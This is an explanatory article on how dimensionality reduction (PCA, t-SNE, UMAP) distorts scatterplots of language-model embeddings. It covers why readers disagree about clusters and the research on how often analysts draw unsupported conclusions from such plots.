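# Communicating uncertainty in interactive scatterplots of neural network embeddings

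## What does a scatterplot of embeddings show, and where does uncertainty enter?

A neural network represents each input it processes, such as a word in its sentence, as a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding often holds hundreds of numbers, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers commonly compute two coordinates from each one and plot it as a dot. Any method that computes such coordinates is a form of dimensionality reduction, and the resulting arrangement of dots is a projection. Analysts use the clusters (groups of dots that appear to belong together), outliers and distances in a projection to draw conclusions about how the network organises its inputs.

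These conclusions are less secure than they look in the plots. Two dimensions cannot hold all the information in hundreds of dimensions, and Nonato and Aupetit (2018) warn in *Multidimensional Projection for Visual Analytics* that the resulting distortions make the visual patterns untrustworthy. People also see different things in the same plot. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on unreliable analysis with dimensionality reduction. Many proposed new techniques, but few examined how to evaluate or interpret the results.

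### The word "cell" in 7,500 sentences

Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, studied whether embeddings reflect changes in a word's meaning. They trained ELMo, an early language model, on about 127 million words of American English from the 1960s to the 2000s. The model processes text in successive layers, each of which represents every word as a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. They took the top layer's vector for each occurrence of "cell", about 7,500 in all, and reduced these vectors to two dimensions.

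The plots for the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s show two loosely separated clusters, and the plot for the 2000s shows three. To find out what the clusters meant, the researchers sampled about 20 dots from the core of each and read the corresponding sentences. The sentences in one cluster were mostly about biological cells, those in another were mostly about prison cells, and those in the new cluster were almost all about mobile phones. Across all the words they examined this way, at least 90% of the sampled dots in a visible cluster shared a sense.

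Results like this make projections popular. Nobody had given the model any information about word senses, yet a new sense appeared as a new patch of dots. But turning a sentence into a dot takes several steps, and each involves a choice.

### Near and far among vectors

One choice is how to measure whether two embeddings are similar. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, define it as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $a$ and $b$ with entries $a_k$ and $b_k$, that is

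$$1 - \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

which runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

A point's nearest neighbour can depend on whether distance is Euclidean or cosine. For example, (0, 1) is closer to (1, 0) than (3, 0) is by Euclidean distance (about 1.41 against 2), but (3, 0) is closer by cosine distance (0 against 1) because it points in the same direction as (1, 0). The two measures rank neighbours identically when all vectors have the same length, but a network's raw vectors may differ in length.

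Cosine distance is the usual choice for text, but it has weaknesses too. Scott and his co-authors note that a language model's embeddings can occupy a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words point in similar directions, and that a few dimensions can dominate the result. Whether two points are close in the original space therefore depends on the distance measure and the layer.

### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

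Kutuzov and his co-authors used principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the three methods analysts of embeddings use most. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each point's position along the first two directions gives its coordinates in the plot. This amounts to viewing the cloud of points from the angle at which it looks widest, and the plot doesn't show variation along the other directions.

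How much variance is lost depends on the data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report that the first two principal components kept 49.1% of the variance in a preprocessed dataset of mouse brain cells. They kept 6.6% for 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into 768-number vectors.

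PCA only discards directions, so it can shrink the Euclidean distance between two points but never increase it. If both axes of a PCA plot have the same scale, dots that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the original space, but dots that are close together may also be far apart there.

The method called t-SNE starts from a different aim. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it as a way to give each data point a place on a two- or three-dimensional map without crowding the points together in the centre. It first converts distances into neighbour weights. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation, the algorithm turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between points $i$ and $j$ into a score $w_{ij}$, then divides that score by the sum of all the scores for point $i$. The result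 is the weight $P_{j|i}$ that point $i$ gives to point $j$:

$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad P_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}$$

The weight falls off steeply with distance, so only near neighbours count for much. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number the analyst fixes through a setting called perplexity. After averaging the weights in both directions, t-SNE computes a corresponding weight $Q_{ij}$ for each pair of dots in the plot, using a curve that falls off more gently, and moves the dots around to minimise

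$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

A pair of close neighbours (large $P_{ij}$) that ends up far apart in the plot (small $Q_{ij}$) adds a large penalty to this sum. A pair that is far apart in the original space has a $P_{ij}$ near zero and adds almost nothing of its own, whether the plot places its points ten centimetres apart or thirty. Long distances in a t-SNE plot therefore carry little information.

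Like t-SNE, UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) emphasises neighbours. It measures distances around each point relative to that point's own nearest neighbours, combines these local views into one network of weighted links, and then searches for a two-dimensional layout whose links match those in the network. De Bodt et al. describe both methods in terms of forces, with neighbouring dots attracting each other while all dots repel each other. The attraction is stronger in UMAP, which makes its clusters tighter and more pronounced. Both methods also start from an initial layout, and a different start can produce a different picture.

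PCA turned the vectors for the Wikipedia paragraphs into a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. From the same vectors, UMAP produced large, clearly separated clusters for topics such as video games or mathematics, and t-SNE emphasised smaller clusters, down to individual countries within the topic of world countries. An analyst counting clusters would get a different answer from each plot because the methods were built to preserve different structure in the data.

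McInnes and his co-authors say that UMAP arguably retains more of the global structure than t-SNE does, but the later review advises against interpreting the distances between clusters with either method. A UMAP plot of "cell" might well separate the three senses more cleanly than PCA did, but it could not establish that phones are "further" from prisons than from biology.

### Why two dimensions cannot keep everything

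Maps of the Earth have a milder form of the same problem, since they lose only one dimension. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2017) uses two of them to explain what goes wrong. Flattening the globe straight onto a sheet puts the front and back on top of each other, so Washington appears right next to Antananarivo, Madagascar. The Mercator projection avoids this by cutting the globe open and unrolling it, but this puts Alaska and Russia at opposite edges of the map, although only a narrow strait separates them.

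False neighbours, such as Washington and Antananarivo, are close in the projection but far apart in the original space. Missing neighbours, such as Alaska and Russia, are the reverse, and Heulot and his co-authors call them "tears". Both terms are relative to a reference point, so one misplaced dot can be a false neighbour of the dots around it and a missing neighbour of the points it belongs with. The same errors can affect entire clusters, which may overlap or split into pieces. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) links the two terms to two questions an analyst may want to check separately: whether the visible features are real, and whether the data have features that the plot hides.

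PCA flattens the data, so distant points can land on top of each other. A true neighbour drops out of a point's nearest neighbours in the plot mainly when false neighbours land closer. Non-linear methods can also unroll the data and cut it, which can separate true neighbours.

Better algorithms can reduce such errors but cannot remove them. For example, three points that all lie at distance 1 from one another fit in a plane as an equilateral triangle, but a fourth point at distance 1 from all three has to sit above the triangle, as the tip of a pyramid. If the four points are drawn in the plane as a square with sides of length 1, the two diagonals measure 1.41 instead of 1. Each further equidistant point needs one more dimension. High-dimensional data often come close to this case, because distances between points tend to become similar as the number of dimensions grows.

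A scatterplot can misrepresent which points are neighbours as well as how far apart they are. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) treated a dataset as a network in which neighbouring points are linked, and studied how many dimensions a layout needs to keep linked points close and unlinked points apart. For an overwhelming fraction of all possible networks, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so no fixed number of dimensions, such as two, is enough as the dataset grows. Clear clusters in the data do not generally remove this limit. Some simple networks, such as chains and rings, do fit in few dimensions, and the theorem does not determine how inaccurate any particular plot is. An analyst looking at "cell" should expect some wrong neighbours but cannot tell from the plot alone where they are.

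### Transformation, representation and interpretation

Distortion is only one source of uncertainty. *Characterizing Uncertainty in the Visual Text Analysis Pipeline* (Haghighatkhah, El-Assady and colleagues, 2022) traces uncertainty from a writer's thought to an analyst's conclusion and identifies six sources. Three arise before any model runs, in the writing, annotation and encoding of the text. The other three apply directly to scatterplots of embeddings.

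Transformation uncertainty comes from computation, above all from the language model that turns text into vectors. In the "cell" study, the researchers took vectors from the top layer because earlier work had found that it gave the best results for their task, but another layer could have produced a different plot. Scott and his co-authors measured the cosine distance between the two senses of ambiguous words such as "bank" at every layer of three newer models. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. A plot of a late layer would therefore tend to show the senses closer together than a plot of a middle layer.

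The late layers still preserved the distinction, but in a form that cosine distance registers poorly. When the researchers moved a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words then matched those of the sentence the vector came from. Even a projection without distortion would share this weakness of cosine distance.

Representation uncertainty arises in turning the vectors into a picture, and it includes false and missing neighbours. In the "cell" plots, for example, the prison uses lie on the right from the 1970s to the 1990s but at the upper left in the 2000s. Most likely, the arrival of the phone uses changed the directions of greatest variation, and with them the axes of the plot, so the prison sense itself need not have moved. The loose boundary between prison and biology in the earlier decades is also hard to interpret, because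 the two senses may overlap in the original vectors or may be separated by a third component that the plot omits.

Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025) use the same three terms in *LayerFlow*, a tool for exploring embeddings, but they count dimensionality reduction itself as transformation. The boundary between the first two terms is therefore partly a matter of convention.

Interpretation uncertainty comes from the reader. One person may see a coherent cluster where another sees scattered dots, and Kutuzov and his co-authors themselves found no clear-cut boundaries between their clusters. Readers who agree on the boundaries can still explain a cluster differently. The new cluster for "cell" looks like a new meaning. Yet in all three of its published example sentences, "cell" modifies another noun, as in "cell phone" or "cell number", whereas in the prison examples it stands alone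 as a noun. The same study found that "phone" forms three stable clusters according to its grammatical role, as subject, object, or modifier in compounds such as "phone number". Grammar may therefore explain part of what separates the new "cell" cluster. The example sentences fit both explanations, and we can't tell from the positions of the dots which is right.

### Accurate readings and shared readings

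A reading of a scatterplot can go wrong by being inaccurate, meaning that it disagrees with the original data, or subjective, meaning that it differs from one reader to the next. The two are easy to confuse. Heulot and his co-authors tested for inaccuracy by highlighting two sets of dots and asking participants whether they belonged to the same cluster, which could be checked against the original distances. Testing for subjectivity only requires comparing readers, not consulting the original data.

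Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and t-SNE provides a striking case. Bergam and his co-authors show that adding the same constant to every squared distance in a dataset leaves the t-SNE result unchanged, because the constant cancels out of the fraction that defines the neighbour weights. Suppose that points within a cluster lie at distance 1 and points in different clusters at distance 2. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances turns these into 31.64 and 31.69. The points are now almost equidistant, and t-SNE still draws the same two well-separated clusters. Any number of readers could look at that plot and agree that the data fall into two sharply distinct groups, and all of them would be wrong about how distinct the groups are. (They would be right about which points are nearest to which, since the order of the distances has not changed.)

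Disagreement between readers is more informative, but only for some questions. If two readers disagree about whether two points are among each other's ten nearest neighbours, one of them must be wrong, and the original vectors will show which. If they disagree about whether the phone cluster reflects meaning or grammar, the vectors may not settle it, and both readers may be partly right. Labelling the cluster "mobile phone" would probably lead them to agree that it reflects meaning, whether or not it does.

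## Why do people see different patterns in the same scatterplot?

Two analysts working on the same data can group the dots in one scatterplot differently, which is a difference in perception, or choose different projections of the data to work from, which is a difference in preference. Both affect how many senses of "cell" an analyst counts, because the count depends on which plot they use and where they see its clusters end.

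### Disagreement about where clusters end

*CLAMS* (Jeon, Quadri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "cluster ambiguity" for the variability in how people group the dots of one scatterplot by eye. It attributes this variability to differences between individuals and to unclear boundaries between clusters. The study covers monochrome scatterplots, in which all dots have the same colour, so readers have to find the groups from the positions alone. Analysts face the same task when they plot unlabelled embeddings.

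Two readers can disagree a lot because of one decision about a boundary. A simple way to measure their agreement is the Rand index, the fraction of all pairs of dots for which they agree on whether the two dots belong together. Suppose a plot has six dots in two loose groups of three. One reader sees two clusters, and the other sees a single cluster with a thin spot in the middle. Of the 15 possible pairs, they agree on the 6 that lie within a group and disagree on the 9 that cross the gap, so their agreement is only 40%.

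Jeon and his co-authors built CLAMS, a measure that predicts a scatterplot's ambiguity, or how much readers will disagree about its clusters. They began with a qualitative study of what makes two clusters look separate, and found factors such as how close the clusters are and how much they differ in size. They then trained a regression model on human judgements to estimate how separable people would find two clusters. CLAMS applies this model to every pair of clusters in a plot and combines the results into a prediction for the whole plot.

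Separability and ambiguity are different quantities. If a share $p$ of readers would call two clusters separate, the chance that two randomly chosen readers disagree about them is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The chance that two randomly chosen readers disagree about whether a plot shows a gap between clusters is about 10% when either 95% or 5% of readers see one. It peaks at 50% when readers are evenly split. A plot can therefore be unambiguous because its clusters are far apart or because they have merged so much that nobody would separate them.

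CLAMS predicted the ambiguity measured with people better than widely used clustering techniques did, and about as well as human annotators. This is useful because a program can check thousands of plots, too many for a panel of readers. But human annotators may not be a very demanding standard. *Dimensionality Reduction Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* (Jeon, 2025), a dissertation on the reliability of these plots, notes that people differ even in what they perceive as ambiguous. It adds that CLAMS cannot explain why a given plot is ambiguous, because the model learned from human judgements without any explicit account of them. CLAMS also works from the picture alone, so a low ambiguity score means that readers will probably agree, not that the clusters exist in the embeddings.

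Earlier measures aimed to capture how people typically read a plot, not how much their readings differ. For example, in *ClustMe*, Abbas, Aupetit, Sedlmair and colleagues (2019) had 31 people rank 435 pairs of scatterplots by the complexity of their cluster patterns, and their measure matched these rankings better than four others did. A measure like this could give the same middling score to a plot that everyone finds moderately complex and to an ambiguous plot that half the readers find simple and half find complicated.

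In *Visual Clustering Factors in Scatterplots*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that distance, density, texture, position, angle and noise influence the clusters people see, while shape and area do not. Some of these factors may affect every reader in the same way, changing the clusters people report without making them disagree.

### The size and density of the dots

What readers see depends partly on how the software draws the dots. In *Modeling The Influence Of Visual Density On Cluster Perception In Scatterplots*, Quadri and Rosen (2020) found that the number of clusters people reported depended on how widely each cluster spreads, how many points there are, how large the dots are and how opaque they are. Dot size and opacity may matter because large, opaque dots fill in the gaps between groups. An analyst who draws 7,500 occurrences of "cell" with large solid dots may see one dark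 mass, where small transparent dots would show two dense regions with a paler band between them.

In one part of the study, participants counted the clusters in artificial plots, where the true number was known. On average, they reported 3.27 fewer clusters than the data contained, with a standard deviation of 2.66. The spread of the clusters had a moderate effect on this error, explaining about 12% of the variance left after accounting for the number of points (partial eta squared of 0.12). The number of points had a small effect (0.02).

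Most of the error therefore came from something else, and Quadri and Rosen point to overlap. If two generated clusters lie on top of each other, readers can't be expected to count two. The standard deviation also combines differences between plots with differences between people, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone.

Two models of the number of clusters a person will see take overlap into account. Both use a merge tree, a structure from topology that records the order in which separate groups join as a threshold changes. Groups join in the distance-based model when the gap between them is small enough, and in the density-based model when the region between them is dense enough to count as part of a cluster. Both models gave reasonable estimates of the number of clusters people reported. The density-based model is useful for design because changing dot size or opacity alters visual density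 without moving any points.

### How earlier plots change later judgements

All of this assumes that a reader would always judge a given plot the same way. In *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair asked whether what people saw earlier changes how they judge a plot. Psychologists distinguish two such effects. In priming, a stimulus influences the response to the next one. For example, people who have just seen a picture of a shower tend to complete "so_p" as "soap", while a picture of bread and butter makes "soup" more likely. In anchoring, an earlier stimulus becomes the reference point for later judgements.

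The researchers ran five studies in which 726 participants, after exclusions, rated how separable two classes of dots looked. Colour already showed each dot's class, so this was easier than finding clusters in a monochrome plot, and the results may not apply exactly to that task.

While browsing an existing collection of 816 scatterplots that two experts had rated for separability, the researchers suspected that the rating of an unclear plot depended partly on the plot before it. They tested this by showing 180 online workers 18 training plots and then four sequences of three. Each sequence opened with two plots that were both clearly separable or both clearly not, and ended with a target plot. As expected, ratings of the two clear targets did not shift. Ratings of one unclear target shifted slightly, and ratings of the other hardly shifted at all.

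These plots differed in shape, density and number of dots, which could have hidden an effect. The researchers therefore switched to pairs of artificial round clouds that differed only in the distance between their centres, and had 43 students rate how separable the clouds looked in 50 of these pairs. The clouds looked clearly inseparable when their centres coincided and clearly separable when the centres were 2.92 standard deviations of a cloud apart. At 2 standard deviations, ratings were middling and varied widely from student to student, so the next two experiments used that plot as the target.

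In both experiments, participants rated four plots on a slider without marks. One group saw the separable plot, then the target, then the inseparable plot, then the target again. The other group started with the inseparable plot. An unrelated task in the middle, rating drawings of networks, was meant to weaken the memory of the first pair. The main difference between the experiments was practice:

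- **With practice (196 participants).** Everyone first judged one clearly separable and one clearly inseparable plot. The two groups then gave the target almost the same average rating the first time, but different ratings the second time. Only the group that had started with the inseparable plot changed its rating of the target between the two occasions.
- **Without practice (243 participants).** The groups now differed on every plot. People who started with the separable plot rated everything as less separable than the other group did, including the two extreme plots. Neither group changed its rating of the target between the two occasions.

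Calero Valdez and colleagues interpret the second result as anchoring. Without practice plots, participants had no frame of reference, so they used their first rating as one and judged later plots against it. This would explain the direction of the effect if people who saw a well-separated plot first rated it below the top of the slider to leave room for more extreme plots. But it is hard to tell whether the two groups saw the target differently or only used the slider differently. The researchers also mention that participants may have remembered their first rating of the target and repeated it.

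Either explanation matters for analysts who compare their interpretations. Two people could have the same visual impression of the boundary between the prison and biology senses of "cell", but one could call it clear and the other weak because they had seen different plots at the start of the day.

The last experiment used far more judgements per person. Eleven colleagues of the researchers and 53 students of human-computer interaction rated 35,105 randomly generated plots on a scale from 1 (clearly inseparable) to 5 (clearly separable). After removing about a fifth of the ratings as outliers, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts a rating from the distance between the clouds in the current plot, $d_{\text{now}}$, and in the one before it, $d_{\text{prev}}$:

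$$\text{rating} = 0.613 + 0.996\,d_{\text{now}} + 0.073\,d_{\text{prev}}$$

The previous plot had about 7% of the influence of the current one. For a plot with a distance of 2, the model predicts a rating of about 2.6 if the clouds in the previous plot coincided and about 2.9 if they were 4 apart. The order was random, so the previous plot is a credible cause of this difference. But the effect is small compared with the model's typical error of 0.89 points, which is three times the largest shift the previous plot could produce. This error includes differences between people, their inconsistency from one moment to the next, and the poor fit of a straight line to a five-point scale.

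In the long series, a well-separated plot raised the rating of the next plot, but in the short experiment without practice, starting with a well-separated plot lowered all later ratings. Because these effects are opposite, a tool could not correct for both with a single adjustment.

### Choosing between projections

Before reading a projection, an analyst usually has to choose one from the many that different methods, settings and runs can produce. Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality* that van der Maaten and Hinton, who developed t-SNE, invited its users to try various settings and keep the result they prefer. However, the plot that users find most attractive may not represent the data most faithfully.

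Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, ran a user study to test for "visual interestingness", their term for a bias towards projections that are attractive or eye-catching over those that represent the structure of the data faithfully. Their results suggest that practitioners have this bias when they select projections for analysis. The bias was stronger when colours showed the class labels and when participants had less time to look.

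Both conditions are common in practice. Analysts often colour the dots by a known category, and someone comparing twenty projections may give each only a few seconds. Colour probably strengthens the bias by making class separation visible at a glance, and a short look leaves little time to think about anything else. A plot in which every colour forms a separate cluster then looks like a success, even if the classes overlap in the original space.

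Jeon traces much of the misuse of t-SNE and UMAP to a preference for projections in which the classes look well separated. Both methods exaggerate this separation, so analysts who choose a plot by eye tend to pick the one that exaggerates it most. A whole team could choose the same plot for this reason, and their agreement would hide the distortion.

### Which projections people call good or misleading

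Morariu and her co-authors studied preferences on a larger scale. They took 11 collections of images, including handwritten digits, portraits and photographs of buildings, and computed projections with seven methods and many settings. After removing near-duplicates, they had 15 to 20 projections per collection. Each plot showed the images as thumbnails in place of points, so participants could notice when unlike images lay close together or similar ones far apart. Participants could also switch to coloured dots.

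The 54 participants saw eight projections of one collection at a time and distributed 15 points among them, giving each at most 4. The limited number of points forced them to choose. They could also mark a projection as bad, and they had no time limit.

On average, UMAP projections were the most popular, followed by t-SNE, then Isomap (an older non-linear method), then PCA and a method that tries to preserve all distances, with two other methods last. This order is close to the one an earlier survey obtained by scoring methods with quality metrics, so people's preferences were not simply at odds with faithfulness. But depending on its settings, UMAP produced some of the most popular projections and some of the least popular.

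The result seems to conflict with the bias that Doh and colleagues found, but the conditions differed. In this study, participants could use thumbnails to check the plot against the data, with no time limit. People may also prefer methods that score well on average and still choose an exaggerated projection in a particular case.

Morariu and colleagues measured subjectivity as the share of judgements about a pair of projections that went against the majority. If eight people prefer projection A and two prefer B, disagreement is 20%. The maximum is 50%. Disagreement averaged 18.5%, ranging from 11% for photographs of single objects to 24% for photographs of Oxford buildings. It tended to be higher for collections that participants found harder to judge.

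The researchers conclude that most people converged on well-defined preferences. The data support this, but less strongly than a comparison with 50% suggests. Each participant saw only eight of the 15 to 20 projections in a collection, so a given pair received roughly five to ten comparisons. With so few comparisons, random choices would often produce a lopsided result, and the minority would average about a third. The observed minority is a little over half of that, so people clearly share some preferences, but their individual tastes still differ a good deal.

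The study then used these judgements to train three models. One classifies projections as good or bad, one predicts which of two projections people would prefer on average, and one ranks a whole set. The models take quality metrics as input, some of which measure how well a projection preserves the original data, and others only how clear its visual patterns are. To check that a model works on unfamiliar data, the researchers trained it on all but one of the collections and tested it on the remaining one.

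Such a model can help an analyst recognize when no option is good. The three best projections of a collection of paintings, for example, scored well below the three best projections of handwritten digits. But the models learn people's preferences, including any preference for plots that look better than they are. An analyst who follows their recommendations will probably choose a plot that colleagues like, which helps people agree but improves accuracy only indirectly.

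### Experts and novices

In 2012, Lewis, van der Maaten and a colleague tested whether training reduces these differences by comparing how experts and novices chose between projections. According to Morariu and colleagues, participants received little information about the original data, and their preferences varied so much that Lewis's team judged them to be largely subjective. Participants with more expertise made more consistent judgements.

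Novices do better when the question is narrower. Calero Valdez and colleagues cite research by Lewis and others to show that novices are largely able to judge how well classes separate, although people often disagree with automatic quality measures. The gap between experts and novices may therefore depend on the task. Viewers can see in the plot whether two coloured clouds overlap, but to choose the best projection they need some idea of what a projection should preserve, which many users lack.

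Greater consistency among experts could mean that they are better at recognising faithful projections, or that they have learned the same conventions, such as a preference for compact, well-separated clusters. Doh and her co-authors found the bias towards interesting plots among practitioners, which is evidence against explaining the consistency by skill alone. The preference study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because more than 85% of its participants were already familiar with machine learning, visualisation and dimensionality reduction.

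### What a display can change

Drawing choices are the easiest source of disagreement to address. *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (2022) describes a score for choosing a plot's design, including marker size and opacity, so that the number of visible clusters matches the number people understand the data to contain. The optimised plots showed clearer clusters, but changing the design made almost no difference for some datasets, whose clusters stayed ambiguous under most settings.

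Another option is to change the positions of the dots. Jeon reports that including the CLAMS score in the search for a projection makes the resulting projections much less ambiguous, with very little loss of faithfulness. This could help teams whose members keep drawing conflicting conclusions from one plot. The risk is that some boundaries are unclear in the data themselves. If the prison and biology senses of "cell" blend into each other in the original vectors, readers are right to hesitate over the boundary, and a plot with a crisp gap would wrongly remove their doubt. Faithfulness scores that average over all the points could easily miss a change in such a small region.

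The effect of earlier plots may be easy to reduce. In the anchoring experiments, two practice plots were enough to make the groups' first ratings of the target converge. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that a tool could show every analyst the same clear and unclear examples before asking how separate two clusters are. Colour and haste both strengthened the bias towards interesting plots, so a tool could also hide the class colours at first and encourage analysts to look for longer.

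Access to the original data probably helps people agree too. Participants who saw thumbnails agreed on most comparisons, whereas those in the 2012 experiment, who knew little about the data, did not. The two studies also differed in their participants, datasets and measures, so the thumbnails may not fully explain the higher agreement. For "cell", the equivalent would be to show the sentence behind each dot.

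Other differences come from the reader. Participants in the design study each seemed to have a preferred look and kept producing it, even though the interface could produce clearer designs. Readers also have different purposes. In the preference study, participants made 129 comments about their ratings, of which 66 were about clusters and 54 were about gradual changes across the plot, such as faces turning from left to right.

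One of the image collections showed 14 people with happy, neutral and sad expressions. A participant remarked that a projection was "clustered by people, not emotions", while another comment noted that sad people were on the left and happy ones on the right. A projection that groups the photographs by person suits an analyst who wants to find individuals, but not one who is interested in expressions. Unless the two analysts first agree on what they are looking for, they will rate the projection differently even if they see the same clusters.

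## Which conclusions do analysts draw that the projection cannot support?

A projection can support some conclusions much better than others. If the uses of "cell" form three patches in a UMAP plot, that is a reason to think there are three groups of uses, but the width of the gaps between the patches is almost no evidence of how much the senses differ. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies how often researchers draw poorly supported conclusions like the one about gaps, and why.

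### Seven tasks

They reviewed 136 published papers and identified seven tasks that people perform on projections. They then rated PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and multidimensional scaling (MDS) for each task, based on their reading of earlier evaluations. MDS places the dots so that distances in the plot match the original distances as closely as possible.

| Task | Example for "cell" | Methods rated suitable |
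|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Which uses are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | Does any use fit none of the groups? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | How many groups of uses are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Judging point distance | How different are these two uses? | PCA, MDS |
| Judging class separation | With dots coloured by decade, how distinct are the decades? | PCA, MDS |
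| Judging cluster distance | Is the phone sense nearer to prison or to biology? | PCA, MDS |
| Judging cluster density | Are the phone uses more alike than the prison uses? | PCA, MDS |

For the first three tasks, it is mostly enough to know which points are neighbours, and t-SNE and UMAP are designed to preserve this information. The other four depend on how far apart points are. Apparent density can mislead, for example, because both methods measure distance relative to each point's own surroundings, which can make a tight cluster and a loose one look equally dense. Class separation is a partial exception because both methods show whether classes mix, though they exaggerate the gap between classes that don't.

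### How well the ratings hold up

Several of these ratings rely on a user study in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Sixty participants looked at 12 methods' projections of eight labelled datasets and circled the dots that answered each question. The researchers scored precision (the share of selected dots that belonged to the correct cluster) and recall (the share of the correct cluster that the participant selected).

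The results for finding clusters support the ratings. UMAP reached 89% on both measures and t-SNE about 85%, significantly better than every other method. But these figures are close to best-case. The study used datasets whose classes separate visibly in at least one projection, and 20 other people, who knew the number and size of the classes, picked the best setting for each method that needed tuning. An analyst with unlabelled embeddings can't check whether the classes separate visibly or use their number and size to choose settings.

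The study does not support the rating for cluster distance. Participants saw one highlighted cluster and had to select the cluster nearest to it. Jeon and colleagues cite the study as evidence that methods such as PCA make people more accurate at this task, but Xia and colleagues rejected that hypothesis. UMAP had the highest precision (44%), significantly better than PCA's 39%. PCA had higher recall (74% against 54%), but this would partly be expected because PCA lets clusters overlap, and a participant who circles a merged blob captures most of the right cluster along with several wrong ones.

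Precision averaged over all 12 methods was 69% for finding clusters, 32% for finding the nearest cluster and 29% for finding the densest. Analysts who switch from UMAP to PCA may therefore still judge distance unreliably. The case for PCA here is based more on how it works and on computed benchmarks than on how well people performed with it.

The rating for outliers is also doubtful. The user study did not test whether participants could spot a point far from all the others. Its closest task was to say which cluster a point near a boundary belonged to. Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points. This ratio has no upper limit in the original data, but in a t-SNE plot of many points it cannot exceed about 3.3, and in their experiments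 it seldom exceeded 0.2.

An analyst who sees no outliers in a t-SNE or UMAP plot should not conclude that the data have none. In t-SNE, the weights that each point gives to the others always add up to 1, so even a very remote point has strong ties to at least one other point, and the algorithm pulls it in. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. UMAP also hid distant outliers, often deep inside clusters.

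### The review of 136 papers

Jeon and colleagues searched the main visualisation journals and conferences for papers on visual analytics, the field that combines computation with interactive graphics. They found 312 papers published since 2008 and kept the 136 that used an existing method to display data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31, although UMAP dates only from 2018.

They defined misuse as applying a method to a task that depends on structure the method does not aim to preserve. A paper counted as correct if all its methods suited the task, as partial misuse if only some did, and as full misuse if none did. If a paper did not name its tasks, the coders inferred them from its examples. For instance, if someone in a case study circled a group of dots to examine it, the coders classified the task as finding clusters.

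Two people coded the papers independently. Their initial agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This level is respectable, but it shows that the categories required a good deal of judgement. The coders resolved their differences in three rounds of discussion.

Most papers used suitable methods for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. A much smaller proportion did so for the four tasks that depend on distances, because researchers kept using t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE accounted for the most cases of misuse, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. Excluding papers older than two well-known guides to reading these plots, published in 2016 and 2019, left a similar pattern. About half the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuse, so the problem is not limited to the newer methods.

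Of the papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Papers that justified using t-SNE or UMAP often appealed to faithfulness, even when the task needed distances that these methods distort. Others called t-SNE a default option. One paper defended t-SNE as stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is more a reason to expect different results from different starting points.

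### Why people choose these methods, and why warnings fail

To learn the reasons for these choices, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of projections, half of them in visual analytics and half in fields such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Four knew of no methods besides PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and two of those four could hardly tell the three methods apart. Five had trouble choosing a final plot because the settings changed it so much.

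Social pressure also influenced participants' choices. Five said that fellow researchers had recommended t-SNE or UMAP, and one had used UMAP "without verification" because an adviser suggested it. Three chose UMAP because they expected reviewers to question anything less familiar. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three methods. Eight had adjusted settings by hand until the plot looked clear or attractive (see the previous section), and four had done so without understanding what the settings did.

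The researchers then asked eight specialists in dimensionality reduction why published warnings had had so little effect. Five blamed software, saying that t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained libraries and that people who try to run other methods often give up. Two said that survey articles are too hard for newcomers, and two suspected that people innately prefer well-separated clusters.

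Jeon and his co-authors point out that libraries for many alternatives already exist, so the obstacle may be that few people know about them or find them easy to use. They recommend tutorials, and software that warns users about unsuitable settings but lets them decide. Fully automatic selection would be easier still, but they worry that it would remove any reason to learn how the methods work.

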